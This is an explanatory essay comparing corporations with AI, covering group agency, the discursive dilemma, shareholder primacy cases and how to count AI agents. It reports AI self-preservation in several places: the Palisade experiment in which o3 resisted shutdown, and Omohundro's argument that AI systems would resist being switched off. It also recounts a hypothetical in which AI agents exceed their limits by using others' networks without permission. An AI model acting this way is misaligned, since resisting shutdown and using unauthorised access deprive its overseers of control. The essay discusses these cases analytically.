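# Corporations as an Analogy for Artificial Intelligence in Philosophy, Law and Science Fiction

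## What is being compared, and who first compared it

The corporation analogy is the idea that large companies and artificial intelligences are alike in some respects. People build both, and both pursue goals and can act against their builders' interests. Some writers describe companies as machines in order to criticise companies, while others search the history of companies for evidence about how AI will turn out. Lawyers have a more practical interest in the analogy, because the law already allows companies to own property and go to court, and could in principle allow AI systems to do the same.

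### What a corporation is

A corporation, or company, is an organisation that the law treats as a person distinct from its owners and staff. It can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Suppose ten people start a bakery and register it as a company. The company, not the ten people, owns the ovens and rents the shop. A customer who breaks a tooth on a stone in the bread has a claim against the company.

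Such a body has no fixed lifespan, and it keeps its name and debts when founders die or shareholders sell. Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law in the late eighteenth century, included this in his definition of a corporation. In his talk *Dude, you broke the Future!* (2017), Charles Stross read that definition to an audience of programmers, including the phrase "perpetual succession under an artificial form", and asked whether it sounded like a piece of software. Stross also recounts how companies became common. Founders in Britain once needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament, but the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 let people register a company for a fee. Later laws added limited liability, so if the bakery fails owing a million pounds, its shareholders lose only the price of their shares, and creditors cannot take their houses.

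The shareholders who own a large company do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which makes the major decisions and appoints the chief executive, and managers and employees do the rest. This creates what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting an agent to act in the interests of a principal who cannot fully watch or instruct them. When directors fight off a hostile takeover, for example, it is hard to tell from outside whether they are protecting the company from a bad buyer or protecting their own seats. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, describes how American courts handle this problem. They normally presume that directors act in the company's best interests, but in 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court narrowed that presumption for takeover fights,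 requiring a board to show that the bid posed a threat and that the board's response was reasonable.

### The terms from AI research

In AI research, an "agent" need not act on anyone's behalf. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which Kuipers quotes, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A thermostat just about meets that definition. The term "AI agent" is now used more narrowly, for an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. An AI agent asked to fix a fault in a program, for example, reads the files, runs tests, edits the code and tries again until the tests pass.

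Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what the people it serves or affects want it to pursue. A system can be misaligned because its designers described the goal badly, or because training gave it a somewhat different goal from the one they intended. Older discussions call an aligned system "friendly" and a misaligned one "unfriendly".

The best-known illustration of misalignment is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It harms people without malice, because they are in its way or contain useful material, and its goal gives their welfare no weight. Elon Musk told a reporter a version in which an AI built to pick strawberries covers the whole surface of the Earth with strawberry fields. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into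 Its Own Worst Fear*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), starts from Musk's version.

A machine could do this only if nobody could stop it, so the thought experiment usually assumes superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A pocket calculator beats everybody at arithmetic but is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else.

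### From Leviathan to "slow AI"

The comparison is older than the computer. Thomas Hobbes began his defence of the sovereign state in *Leviathan* (1651) by arguing that a watch, or any other engine that moves by springs and wheels, has an artificial life, because life is only a motion of limbs. The heart is a spring, the nerves are strings and the joints are wheels. Human skill can also imitate man himself by making the state, "an artificial man" bigger and stronger than the natural one and intended to protect him. In this artificial man, sovereignty is the soul, officials are the joints, reward and punishment are the nerves, counsellors are the memory, and laws are an artificial reason and will. Men are both its material and its makers. Hobbes was writing about the state, not trading companies, but he had already connected a device that people make, a collective composed of people, and the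 purpose for which they form it.

Three centuries later Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explicitly included corporations in the comparison. In the 1954 revision of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he discusses a proposal by a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, for a machine that would govern a state by calculating how populations behave. Wiener thought such a machine far too crude to seize power, but he feared the people who would use it and the danger of handing decisions to anything that carries out instructions literally. His example was W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for money and gets it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. Wiener warned that a machine that cannot learn would be like the paw, and that one that can learn would not necessarily decide as we would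 have. He extended the warning to "machines of flesh and blood", including bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations, arguing that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that they are alive. Wiener had thus described, for both companies and computers, something close to what AI researchers now call the alignment problem.

In 2012 Kuipers gave the first careful statement of the idea in terms of modern AI, arguing that a corporation meets the textbook definition of an intelligent agent. It has goals, makes plans and spends resources on carrying them out. It stores some knowledge in databases and memos, and much more in the heads and habits of its members. It draws inferences through set business procedures, or by having colleagues check one person's proposal against the company's goals before anyone acts on it. Kuipers conceded that independence comes in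 degrees. A tiny company does whatever its founder does, but Apple was able to fire Steve Jobs in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs were one agent. It is harder to show that Apple was anything more than the managers who outmanoeuvred him, and Kuipers himself allows that the episode can be described as office politics.

Kuipers also described how companies differ from people, which most later writers did not. He thought that corporations are probably not conscious, and that without feelings they cannot have the shame or guilt that keeps most people decent where the law does not apply. Companies can also split, merge and own one another, and anyone can set up a dummy company to hide who is responsible for something. He feared humanity's subjugation rather than its extinction, and cited chickens and dairy cows as precedents. He did not think this outcome was inevitable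 because, on his reading, American law lets directors consider workers, customers and the environment if they can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interest. He also imagined a company, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or shareholders.

Bloggers were making the same comparison more loosely. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 post on Quiet Babylon, discusses a scenario in which people press a button whenever an AI gives a good answer, and the AI eventually works out that it can get more presses by killing everyone and automating the button. With many caveats, the post argues that corporations are already something like this AI. It suggests that pursuing profit was for a long time close to improving human life, though not identical to it, and that the two may now be diverging.

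In December 2017 two science fiction writers popularized the idea within weeks of each other. Chiang, in an essay for BuzzFeed News, wrote that we already live among machines incapable of questioning their own aims and that "we just call them corporations". Stross, speaking at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, called companies "very old, very slow" AIs. Both held that technology billionaires who fear a runaway AI are describing their own businesses. Boing Boing (2017) reported Stross's talk under the heading of "slow AIs", and the writer of the report said he shared the view. Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017) criticized Chiang's essay from an economist's perspective, calling it "an incoherent mess".

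Kuipers, Chiang and Stross all doubted that AI itself would threaten humanity as it does in the thought experiments. Kuipers put the risk of a robot takeover at "very small", and Stross dismissed the self-improving superintelligence as religion in disguise. The comparison therefore became famous as a criticism of companies, and its best-known proponents never meant it as a forecast about machines.

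### Three conclusions from one comparison

People who accept that companies are something like misaligned superintelligences disagree about what follows, mostly along political lines.

Some writers conclude that companies are the same kind of danger as the imagined machine, and that governments should control them far more tightly or abolish them. Kuipers and Chiang lean this way, but Kuipers writes that eliminating corporations is not an option, and Chiang asks companies to rethink how they practise capitalism without abandoning it.

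Others find the same companies reassuring. Corporations have had a large part in an enormous rise in wealth and well-being over the past two centuries, with side effects they consider minor. If corporations are misaligned superintelligences and this is their effect on the world, people who hold this view see little reason to worry about another one.

A more practical response is that lawmakers and engineers could perhaps borrow some of the ways societies restrain companies and apply them to AI. Companies do cause harm, but these restraints have worked well enough that companies produce useful things and have not killed everybody. People can hold this view whether they think well or badly of companies in general, which may be why it appeals to those who want to get on with practical work.

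People who find the comparison reassuring and people who put it to practical use both reverse its historical direction. Hobbes and Wiener used the familiar machine to describe an organisation. Predicting how AI will behave, or what will restrain it, means starting from the familiar company and reasoning towards the machine. This requires a closer likeness, because a description can be useful despite many unmentioned differences, but a prediction can fail if it overlooks the one difference that produces the outcome.

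### How to test an analogy

One way to test the analogy is to list the features the two things share and those they don't, then ask whether the conclusion depends on a shared one. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) parodies Chiang with an argument that skips the last step. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, so stars are the real fusion power plants, and so the future will never contain fusion power. Stars and fusion plants both release energy by fusing light atomic nuclei, so the Sun is good evidence that fusion can yield a great deal of energy. It doesn't follow that a power plant must be the size of the Sun, because a star holds its fuel together by gravity and a plant would use magnets or lasers. Neither the similarities nor the differences imply that nobody will build one. The parody is a little hard on Chiang,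 whose main interest was in where the fear of AI comes from, but that fear could be correct even if its origin is embarrassing.

Companies and AI systems are both made by humans, have goals, and can do things no single person could do. But companies consist of people, who think and hold meetings at human speed and can refuse an order, talk to a newspaper or resign. The reassuring conclusion that AI will be tolerable, as companies have been, depends on why companies have been tolerable, which their record alone does not explain. If the reason is that the people inside them would not do certain things, or that companies move slowly enough for governments to catch up, then their record is little evidence about software that has neither property. If the reason is competition and courts, the record is better evidence, provided that competition and courts would constrain AI equally well.

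*The UFAI among us*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI"), proposed that companies have come to value loyalty, status and independence much as humans do, and that other AIs might therefore do so too. One reader objected that companies cannot "foom", the forum's slang for improving oneself so quickly that nobody can keep up. Another answered that this was true but irrelevant to what companies reveal about an AI's values. A further reply was that it was relevant to how capable an AI would be and how much effort it would put into improving itself. Both replies can be right, because a difference between companies and AI can affect predictions about an AI's capability without affecting predictions about its values. Other readers raised a more damaging point about the values themselves, which was that companies consist of humans and could have picked up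 human values from them. If so, companies resemble people because they have human members, which an AI does not.

The thread also included a complaint that some people who call corporations unfriendly superintelligences never say the same of governments or religions, though these too are large organisations with aims of their own. The complaint doesn't apply to Kuipers, whose category expressly includes unions, governments and churches. Someone who applies the label only to businesses needs to name the feature that sets businesses apart and show that AI has it.

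Companies fight for survival, and Kuipers explains this by selection, since companies that did not protect themselves have gone under. A robot is designed, he adds, and may or may not have such a drive, so the behaviour of companies does not show that an AI would resist being switched off. But the AI researcher Steve Omohundro has argued that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep itself running, because it cannot achieve the goal once it has stopped. If he is right, an AI may well resist, but for a reason that does not depend on the comparison with companies.

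## Agency: can a company or an AI system act in its own right?

Kuipers's example of Apple firing Steve Jobs left it unclear whether the company had acted or only some of its managers. Much of the comparison with AI depends on the answer. "Apple wanted Jobs out" may only be a short way of saying that some people at Apple wanted him out, in which case a company is just a named group of people. But if Apple had a goal of its own, then people have already made agents that are not themselves people.

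In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List argues that some companies have goals of their own and therefore belong in the same category as some AI systems.

### Three conditions for an agent

List calls something an intentional agent if it meets three conditions:

- Some of its internal states represent the world, rightly or wrongly. These are its beliefs.
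- Others set what it is trying to bring about. These are its desires or goals.
- It can act on its surroundings, and it chooses actions that would further its goals if its beliefs were true.

His example is a man who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. A group agent is an organised collective, such as a company or a state, that meets the three conditions in its own right.

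The bakery with ten founders seems to meet them. Its sales ledger shows that the rye bread sells out by ten every morning, and its board has resolved to raise profits by a tenth. The manager orders more rye flour on the basis of both. A person places the order, but the ledger and the resolution would remain if she left, and her successor would probably place the same order.

An AI agent repairing a program seems to meet them as well. It keeps track of which tests have failed and which files it has read, partly in a running text record and partly in the model's internal activity. Its goal comes from the user's instruction, which the model interprets according to its training. It uses this information and its goal to choose its next edit.

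These conditions are easy to meet because they do not require consciousness, feelings or any grasp of right and wrong. A thermostat arguably meets them, with its temperature reading as the belief and its setting as the goal. List accepts that agents range from very simple to very complex, but he thinks some of the more limited AI systems are better described as advanced tools. He therefore needs a further argument to show that calling a company an agent is more than a figure of speech.

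### The argument from explanation

List's argument has two premises.

1. We cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave unless we treat them as intentional agents.
2. If we cannot explain something's behaviour without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has that property.

It follows that we have a provisional reason to believe that these collectives really are agents.

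The first premise is a claim about social science. Economists model the firm as a single actor that maximises profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a strategic game. List even suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the economist's picture of a rational, self-interested actor better than any human being does. But economists set this model aside when they study the principal-agent problem, which arises because managers and shareholders want different things. Whether we need to treat a company as one agent therefore seems to depend on what we are trying to explain. List replies that a group can be an agent however much its members disagree and struggle for power, so long as an observer still needs the group's goals to explain what it does overall.

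The second premise comes from the philosophy of science. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they cannot explain certain phenomena without them, and List applies the same standard to companies. This reason for belief is provisional because a better theory might not need the property.

The argument covers only some groups. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent explains nothing. List also excludes striking workers and villagers who cooperate on a public good, because they share an aim but still act as individuals. A trade union with officers, funds and a rule book has a much better claim to being an agent.

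*How to Count AIs* (2026), by the law and philosophy scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, makes a similar argument about software. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to organise a poetry reading, and the agent picks the venue, draws up the guest list and deals with clashing schedules. Neither the user nor the developer considered these questions, so no human decided them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think the simplest description is that the AI decided, and that calling it a "mere tool" explains less as such cases multiply. Their conclusion is more limited than List's, however. They want lawmakers to be able to predict and influence AI agents, and for that purpose it is enough that AIs behave as if they had goals.

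### The intentional stance and the Turing test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can predict usefully and in quantity by taking what he calls the intentional stance. To take this stance towards something is to assume that it has beliefs and goals, and to predict that it will do whatever serves those goals if the beliefs are true. We do this with a chess opponent, and with a rival bakery that we expect to cut its prices when we open next door. We could try it on a volcano, but physics predicts its behaviour much better. List follows other theorists of group agency in holding that companies are intentional systems.

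List points out that this test closely resembles the Turing test. Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with whether a computer could do well in an imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with it and tries to tell it from a human. A narrower version could test whether a self-driving car handles heavy traffic just as a human driver would. Dennett and Turing both replace a question about what goes on inside a system with one about how observers can treat it. List expects the two tests to give mostly the same results, since anything we can interpret as an agent should do well at imitating one, and vice versa.

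He thinks an agent is whatever meets the three conditions, not whatever passes either test. He treats our success in interpreting something as good evidence that it meets the conditions, whereas Dennett thinks there is no further fact for that success to be evidence of.

List goes further and suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence. He relies on functionalism, the view that something is an agent because of how its states work together, whatever it is made of. On this view, humans and animals run on biological hardware, robots on electronic hardware, and companies on social hardware, meaning people who follow procedures. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, the programme of an Oxford workshop, likewise describes group agency as "a sort of artificial agency". It also raises the possibility that AI systems could become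 members of group agents, which would combine different kinds of hardware in one organisation.

The claim is partly a matter of definition. If "artificial intelligence" covers anything people have made that has the capacities of an agent, companies qualify, but we learn little from this about how similar they are to software. List himself notes one large difference. A company's attitudes depend on those of its members, and it cannot act unless some of them act. An AI system's designers make it what it is, but they are not parts of it. The bakery stops if all its staff stay at home, whereas an AI agent carries on without its designers.

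### How a board can reach a view that its members reject

List and Philip Pettit think that a company's view on a question often cannot simply be the view of most of its directors, because of a problem they call the discursive dilemma. If they are right, there is more reason to believe in group agents. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) describes the dilemma as a general version of a paradox that legal scholars had found in courts with several judges.

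Suppose the bakery has three directors and a policy of opening a second shop if and only if there is enough demand (p) and the bank will lend the money (q). The directors vote as follows.

| | p: there is enough demand | q: the bank will lend | p and q: open the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

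Every director is consistent. Director B doubts that the bank will lend and Director C doubts that there is enough demand, so each rightly votes against the shop. But the board as a whole now holds that there is enough demand, that the bank will lend, and that these are not both true. An employee will sign a lease if they read only the first two results, but not if they read the third.

To avoid the contradiction, the board cannot settle every question by a separate vote. It could vote only on demand and the bank and let the decision follow from those answers, which List and Pettit call the premise-based procedure. The bakery would then open the shop, although two of its three directors think it should not. Or the board could vote only on whether to open. The bakery would then not open the shop, and the board would have to withdraw one of its answers about demand and the bank, or have no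 official view on them.

List mentions the extreme possibility that a group may hold an attitude none of its members shares. Suppose the shop also needs a suitable site (r). Director A now accepts p and q but doubts the site, B accepts p and r but doubts the bank, and C accepts q and r but doubts the demand. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so under the premise-based procedure the bakery opens the shop, even though all three directors would have said no if asked directly.

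In their book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit draw on a series of mathematical results to argue that neither majority voting nor any plausible and equally simple method can guarantee a consistent set of group views if it settles each question purely from the members' views on that question. Letting Director A decide everything would guarantee consistency, but the company's views would then just be A's views. Pettit had already argued that any group that professes purposes will eventually run into the dilemma, and will have to impose consistency on the group's views as a whole instead of relying on the consistency of each member. List and Pettit conclude that such a group has to form attitudes that do not simply reflect its members' attitudes, and in this sense has to develop "a mind of its own".

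They still hold that the group's mind depends on its members. In their account the group's attitudes supervene on what the members contribute, meaning that the attitudes cannot differ unless the contributions do. In the example, the directors' votes on p and q, together with the procedure, completely determine what the bakery does, and their opinions about the shop itself have no effect.

### The internal decision structure

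In the 1980s, the philosopher Peter French had already located a company's agency in its rules. He held that every company has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is a chart of posts and levels that shows who answers to whom and who may decide what. The other is a set of rules, including the company's established policies, for recognising which decisions are the company's.

French borrowed the philosopher Donald Davidson's idea that one event can be described in several ways, and that someone is its agent if they did it intentionally under at least one of those descriptions. Suppose three people raise their hands, one because they hope for a bonus, another because they want to please the chairman, and the third because they want to go home. The event can be described as three people moving their arms for private reasons. But if they are a company's board voting on a lease at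 a properly called meeting, the same event is also the company approving the lease for its own reason, which is that the lease fits its policy of expansion.

In an AI agent, the program that surrounds the language model determines which events inside the system count as the system's actions, much as the rules of a board meeting do for a company. The model produces only text. If it writes an instruction to delete a file, the file is deleted only if the surrounding program recognises the text as a command and carries it out.

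Critics of French objected that an organisation chart rarely shows how managers make decisions. If two directors agreed on the lease over dinner, the vote only ratified what those two people wanted. This is true of many companies, and it suggests that a company can have the full formal structure but very little agency of its own. The objection is weaker where the procedure changes the outcome, as when the bakery opens a shop that no director wanted.

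### Are a company's intentions only shorthand?

The oldest objection to group agents is that sentences about them are shorthand for sentences about people. On this view, "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" means that its managers, directors or shareholders intend to increase them. List replies with the argument from explanation. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) argues that this reply fails.

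Spiegel starts from the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's work on the evolution of cooperation. On Tomasello's interpretation, when chimpanzees hunt monkeys together, each one is trying to catch the monkey for itself. Early humans who hunted antelope had a common goal, and each knew their own part and their partner's. Much later, people learned to cooperate with strangers through shared norms. Spiegel thinks such mechanisms are enough to explain organised groups, so a company consists of many individuals who synchronise their behaviour, and there is no agent besides them.

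She grants that it is convenient to talk as if there were one, just as it is convenient to describe a gas by its temperature and pressure. But physicists can derive those descriptions from the motion of the molecules, and she sees no reason in principle why researchers, perhaps with the help of AI, could not similarly describe the behaviour of groups through their members, even if the description became very long. She also thinks that List and Pettit misread the discursive dilemma, which shows that the directors have failed to form a collective view. One can then loosen the requirements on the voting procedure, or recognise that members usually go along with its result, without introducing a group mind.

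Spiegel is right that someone who knows how each director voted and what the procedure is can work out everything in the bakery example. But the gas example is awkward for her, because temperature is real even though it is nothing more than the motion of molecules. List and Pettit make a similar claim about companies when they say that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions. Both sides accept that people carry out everything a company does. They disagree about whether a stable, goal-directed pattern in what those people do is enough to make the company an agent, and the dilemma cannot settle that.

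Whether the bakery is a real agent matters less for the comparison with AI than it might seem. Either way, its parts are human beings, any of whom can refuse to sign the lease, and anyone who wants to predict what it will do has to know its procedures as well as its people.

### Can something behave like an agent without being one?

Another objection, which applies to machines as much as to companies, is that Dennett's test is too easy to pass. Arbel and colleagues mention that *E. coli* bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins, and that the dodder, a parasitic vine, grows towards tomato plants in preference to wheat. They use these examples to show that something can respond to what helps or harms it without being sophisticated, but a sceptic can also use them against Dennett's test. We can predict the vine's growth quite well by supposing that it wants tomatoes, but few people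 would conclude that it has beliefs about them.

Dennett could reply that the vine is a very simple intentional system, and that the word has no deeper meaning that would exclude it. List has to answer differently, because he treats successful prediction as evidence that the three conditions hold, and evidence can mislead. He would ask whether the system really has states that represent the world and states that set its goals.

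A company's goals are easier to find out than an AI system's. An investigator can read the company's minutes, budget and emails, and can question its staff. Some of the documents will be for show, but there are usually enough to check against one another. Engineers can inspect the billions of numbers that make up an AI model, but they understand little of what the numbers mean, so they infer the system's goals mostly from its behaviour. As Arbel and his co-authors point out, two AIs can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one.

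Language models raise a special difficulty because they learn from a vast amount of writing by and about people who want things. A model can write the lines of a determined detective, or of a computer that is afraid to die, without wanting anything itself, just as an actor can play Macbeth without wanting to be king. This weakens the link that List expected between imitating an agent and being one, since a model may do well in a written conversation simply because it was trained to continue human text.

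The best reply is to judge a model less by what it writes about itself and more by what it gets done. People already judge companies this way. A bakery's spending, for example, is better evidence of its goals than its slogan about serving the community. Arbel and his co-authors describe how developers turn a text predictor into something that pursues goals. After the initial training, the model has no particular goal, except perhaps to predict the next piece of text. Developers then reward it for following instructions and keeping to guidelines. They also give it many mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward it for solving them. In the process it learns to abandon approaches that fail, try others and keep going. If such a system tries a fifth repair after four have failed, and the program then works, it is hard to say which of List's three conditions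 its perseverance fails to meet.

This reply does not settle what the agent is. The same model will pursue a different goal if it gets different instructions, so it may be more accurate to apply the three conditions to the model together with its instructions, memory and tools. One model could then be part of thousands of agents at once.

### Counting AI agents

Companies rarely pose this problem, because the law settles where each one begins and ends. A company begins when it is registered, its charter and the law determine who may act for it, and it stays the same company however often its people change. A court can hold it responsible for wrongdoing by its staff even when nobody can establish which employee was at fault. The legal boundaries can be artificial, since one business with a single plan can register forty companies and each is legally separate, but anyone can look them up.

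*How to Count AIs* opens with a story, set in 2030, in which several AI systems work on one task. A user taps "Yes" when the Claude app offers to speed up a slow home internet connection. The AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself. Some of them measure the network, and others consult a service that runs on GPT-7, a model from a different company. A group of small, cheap Qwen agents examines the router and looks for nearby access points, while the Alexa that manages the house coordinates with the rest. Twenty minutes later, Alexa announces that the connection could be 60% better, and the user declines to read the details.

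Three months later, two FBI agents are at the door. The home network has been illegally using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. The user asks Claude to investigate. The Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced network mapping service with its own AIs, and an AI calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the routes. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and no one admits to running that build. MeshBoost claims that its AIs only pass on what users supply.

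The original Claude and its seventeen copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. The GPT-7 modules come from another developer, but they worked so closely with the Claudes that they might all count as one agent. The Qwen agents might be no more agents in their own right than a person's fingers are.

Arbel and his co-authors give two reasons for identifying AI agents. Courts need to connect what an AI did with the human who made or used it, which they call thin identity. If lawmakers also want to influence AI agents directly, by fining them or taking away their resources, they have to sort the AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, which the co-authors call thick identity. Their example is a pair of twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna,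 punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if each twin is content so long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to everything while Betty carries on, and only punishing both will work. A legal system has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, because only in the second do they share goals.

This is difficult to apply to software. AIs from different companies can work as a team, and an AI can exist for only the few minutes a task takes. An agent that lasts longer may receive a new model, new instructions and new memories until nothing of the original remains. A company can survive that much change because its registration continues, but an AI agent has no registration. Copying is an even harder problem because a copy can include the model alone, the agent's instructions too, or also the record of everything the agent has done.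 If two copies then diverge, it is unclear which of them, if either, is the original.

An experiment from 2025 suggests that the number of copies may affect how an AI behaves. Researchers at Palisade Research tested whether models would interfere with an attempt to shut them down, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of the first 100 runs. It resisted less when the researchers wrote of shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". When they added that the computer held the only copy of the model, and that it would never run again after a shutdown, every model that had already resisted did so more. Arbel and his co-authors think this suggests that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. The evidence is thin, because the added sentence also made the shutdown sound final and dramatic, and the models may have reacted to that. A better test would compare that sentence with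 an equally dramatic one saying that other copies were still running.

Counting agents by their goals may also be circular, because we usually infer something's goals from its actions, and to do that we must already know which actions are its own. To avoid this, the article proposes the "A-corp", a company owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs. It would give a shifting collection of software a registered identity like the bakery's.

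## Goals: does a company pursue profit as a machine pursues its objective?

Registration settles where a company begins and ends, but not what the company is trying to achieve. Stross and Chiang both thought the answer was obvious, and their comparison of companies with runaway AI depends on it. Neither wrote the argument out in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Companies are artificial things that pursue goals.
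2. Their goal is profit, or growth.
3. They pursue it regardless of anything else people value.
4. What people fear in AI is an artificial thing that pursues one goal regardless of anything else people value.

The argument concludes that companies already are what people fear. Its first premise holds for many companies on List's account of group agents, and anyone who prefers Spiegel's account can read it as a claim about what the people in a company do together. The claims about what the goal is, and how single-mindedly companies pursue it, are harder to defend.

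### Profit, revenue or growth

Stross describes Elon Musk's companies as maximisers of batteries (Tesla), payload in orbit (SpaceX) and solar panels (Solar City), and adds that all three are structured to maximise the return on shareholders' investment. He says every company also has an implicit goal of generating revenue, because a company that makes no money goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Chiang writes more about growth and market share, and thinks every tech start-up would like to grow exponentially until it has a monopoly. The argument is still in use, and *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (Mishra, 2025) describes companies as relentlessly pursuing profit.

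A company's revenue can rise, or the company can grow, while its profit falls. If the bakery halves its prices, it may sell so much more bread that its revenue rises while its profit disappears. Opening a second shop may lower its profit this year but raise it in ten years. Bostrom's imaginary machine doesn't face these conflicts, because its goal is a number of paperclips.

Stross also compares making money to breathing. This counts against seeing a company as a profit maximiser, because a mammal has to breathe but does not try to breathe as much as possible. A company that needs revenue to survive has a reason to earn enough, and how much is enough depends on its competitors and lenders. Stross later concedes that real companies, unlike the paperclip maximiser, have "multiple agendas", including their overt purpose, profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge.

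### What courts require of directors

Many people believe the law requires directors to maximise profit. If it did, every company would have something like an objective written into it.

The usual evidence is a dispute at the Ford Motor Company. As Financial History (2022) recounts, John and Horace Dodge had supplied Henry Ford's first parts and accepted a 5% stake each because he could not pay them. The company paid them large special dividends until 1916, when Ford announced that he would spend the money on expansion, hire more people and cut the price of his cars. The brothers sued. According to the opinion in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the company then held nearly $54 million in cash or its equivalent. The brothers' lawyers argued that Ford meant to give more people jobs and cheap cars, and that this was a worthy aim but not one for a business corporation.

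Ford's written defence was more commercial. He said the company had cut its prices almost every year for eight or ten years and had prospered by it. The touring car that once cost over $900 now cost $360, the company was behind on its orders, and the sales department thought it could sell ten times as many trucks as the factory could make. The trial court nevertheless ordered a dividend of $19,275,385.96 and barred Ford from building a smelting plant. The Michigan Supreme Court upheld the dividend, saying that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders". But it let him build the plant, because it considered judges poorly placed to second-guess a business plan.

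The legal scholar Lynn Stout thought that lawyers should stop teaching the case as a statement of the law. Jalopnik reports that she regarded the famous passage as an off-hand remark. She read the decision as protecting minority shareholders from a man who controlled the company, which the court could have done without any theory of what companies are for. Rhee (2023) similarly writes that the court "gratuitously remarked" on the subject. Stout also argued that shareholders have no single interest for directors to maximise, because some will sell tomorrow while others will hold their shares for thirty years, and some also own shares in competitors, work for the company or breathe the air near its factory.

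It is not even clear what Ford Motor was pursuing. In *Dodge v. Ford: What Happened and Why?* (2021), the legal scholar Mark Roe argues that Henry Ford had a very profitable monopoly and had raised his workers' pay so much partly because he needed their cooperation to keep it. Roe argues that Ford could not explain this in court without damaging the brand among workers and customers. Jalopnik adds that the Dodges wanted to build cars themselves and needed their dividends to do it. The decision to withhold dividends can therefore be read as generosity, protection of a monopoly or an attempt to deprive a rival of money. People who infer a company's goal from what it does, or from what its head says under oath, can easily be wrong.

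Shareholder primacy has better support in a later case from Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. In 2004, eBay bought 28.4% of Craigslist, a classified advertising site that ran most advertisements for free. The founder, Craig Newmark, and the chief executive, James Buckmaster, held the rest of the shares and dominated the board. According to Chandler's (2010) opinion in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, eBay launched a competing site in 2007, and the two men then adopted several measures against eBay, partly to protect Craigslist's culture. The court let them keep a staggered board, which stopped eBay from electing a director by itself, but cancelled a share issue and a "poison pill", a plan that penalises a shareholder for buying more shares, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

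Kuipers quotes the court's statement that the directors, having chosen a for-profit form, had "to promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders", which troubled people who want companies to have wider aims. But the court could have struck down the poison pill without this reasoning, since a board must show that it is responding proportionately to a real threat. The court stopped two owners from using the company's powers against a third, but it let them run the site much as before and did not order Craigslist to start charging for its advertisements.

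Under the business judgment rule, which Kuipers describes as a presumption in the directors' favour, a court will not normally ask whether a decision was the most profitable one available. If the bakery's board raises wages, it can say that well-paid bakers stay longer, and a judge will rarely look further. The main exception in Kuipers's account is the *Revlon* decision of 1986, which requires a board to get the highest price for its shareholders once a sale of the company has become inevitable. Directors have something close to a single number to maximise only in that situation.

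Since 2013, Delaware has also let founders form public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, incorporated as one in 2021. Directors of these companies must balance the public benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This duty is difficult to enforce because only shareholders can sue over it, and they usually need to hold 2% of the shares or shares worth a large sum.

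In the early 2000s, the legal scholar Joel Bakan drew a harsher conclusion from shareholder primacy in his book *The Corporation* and the accompanying documentary film. He compared companies to psychopaths, because they use other people for their own ends and feel no guilt. Kuipers replies that this may be true of some companies, possibly many, but that the law does not make it true of all of them. The absence of guilt also does not separate good companies from bad ones. A children's hospital, as an institution, feels no guilt either, and it differs from a tobacco company in what it does.

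### What pulls a company off its objective

Even a board that resolves to maximise profit has to rely on people who want other things. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the example of an executive who passes up a gain for the company because he fears personal legal liability. Some companies behave as though their executives were lazy. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company would get most of the benefit, while the people who arranged it would risk prison. This is the principal-agent problem again, but here it protects outsiders, because managers who put their own interests ahead of the company's profit have a reason not to arrange the murder.

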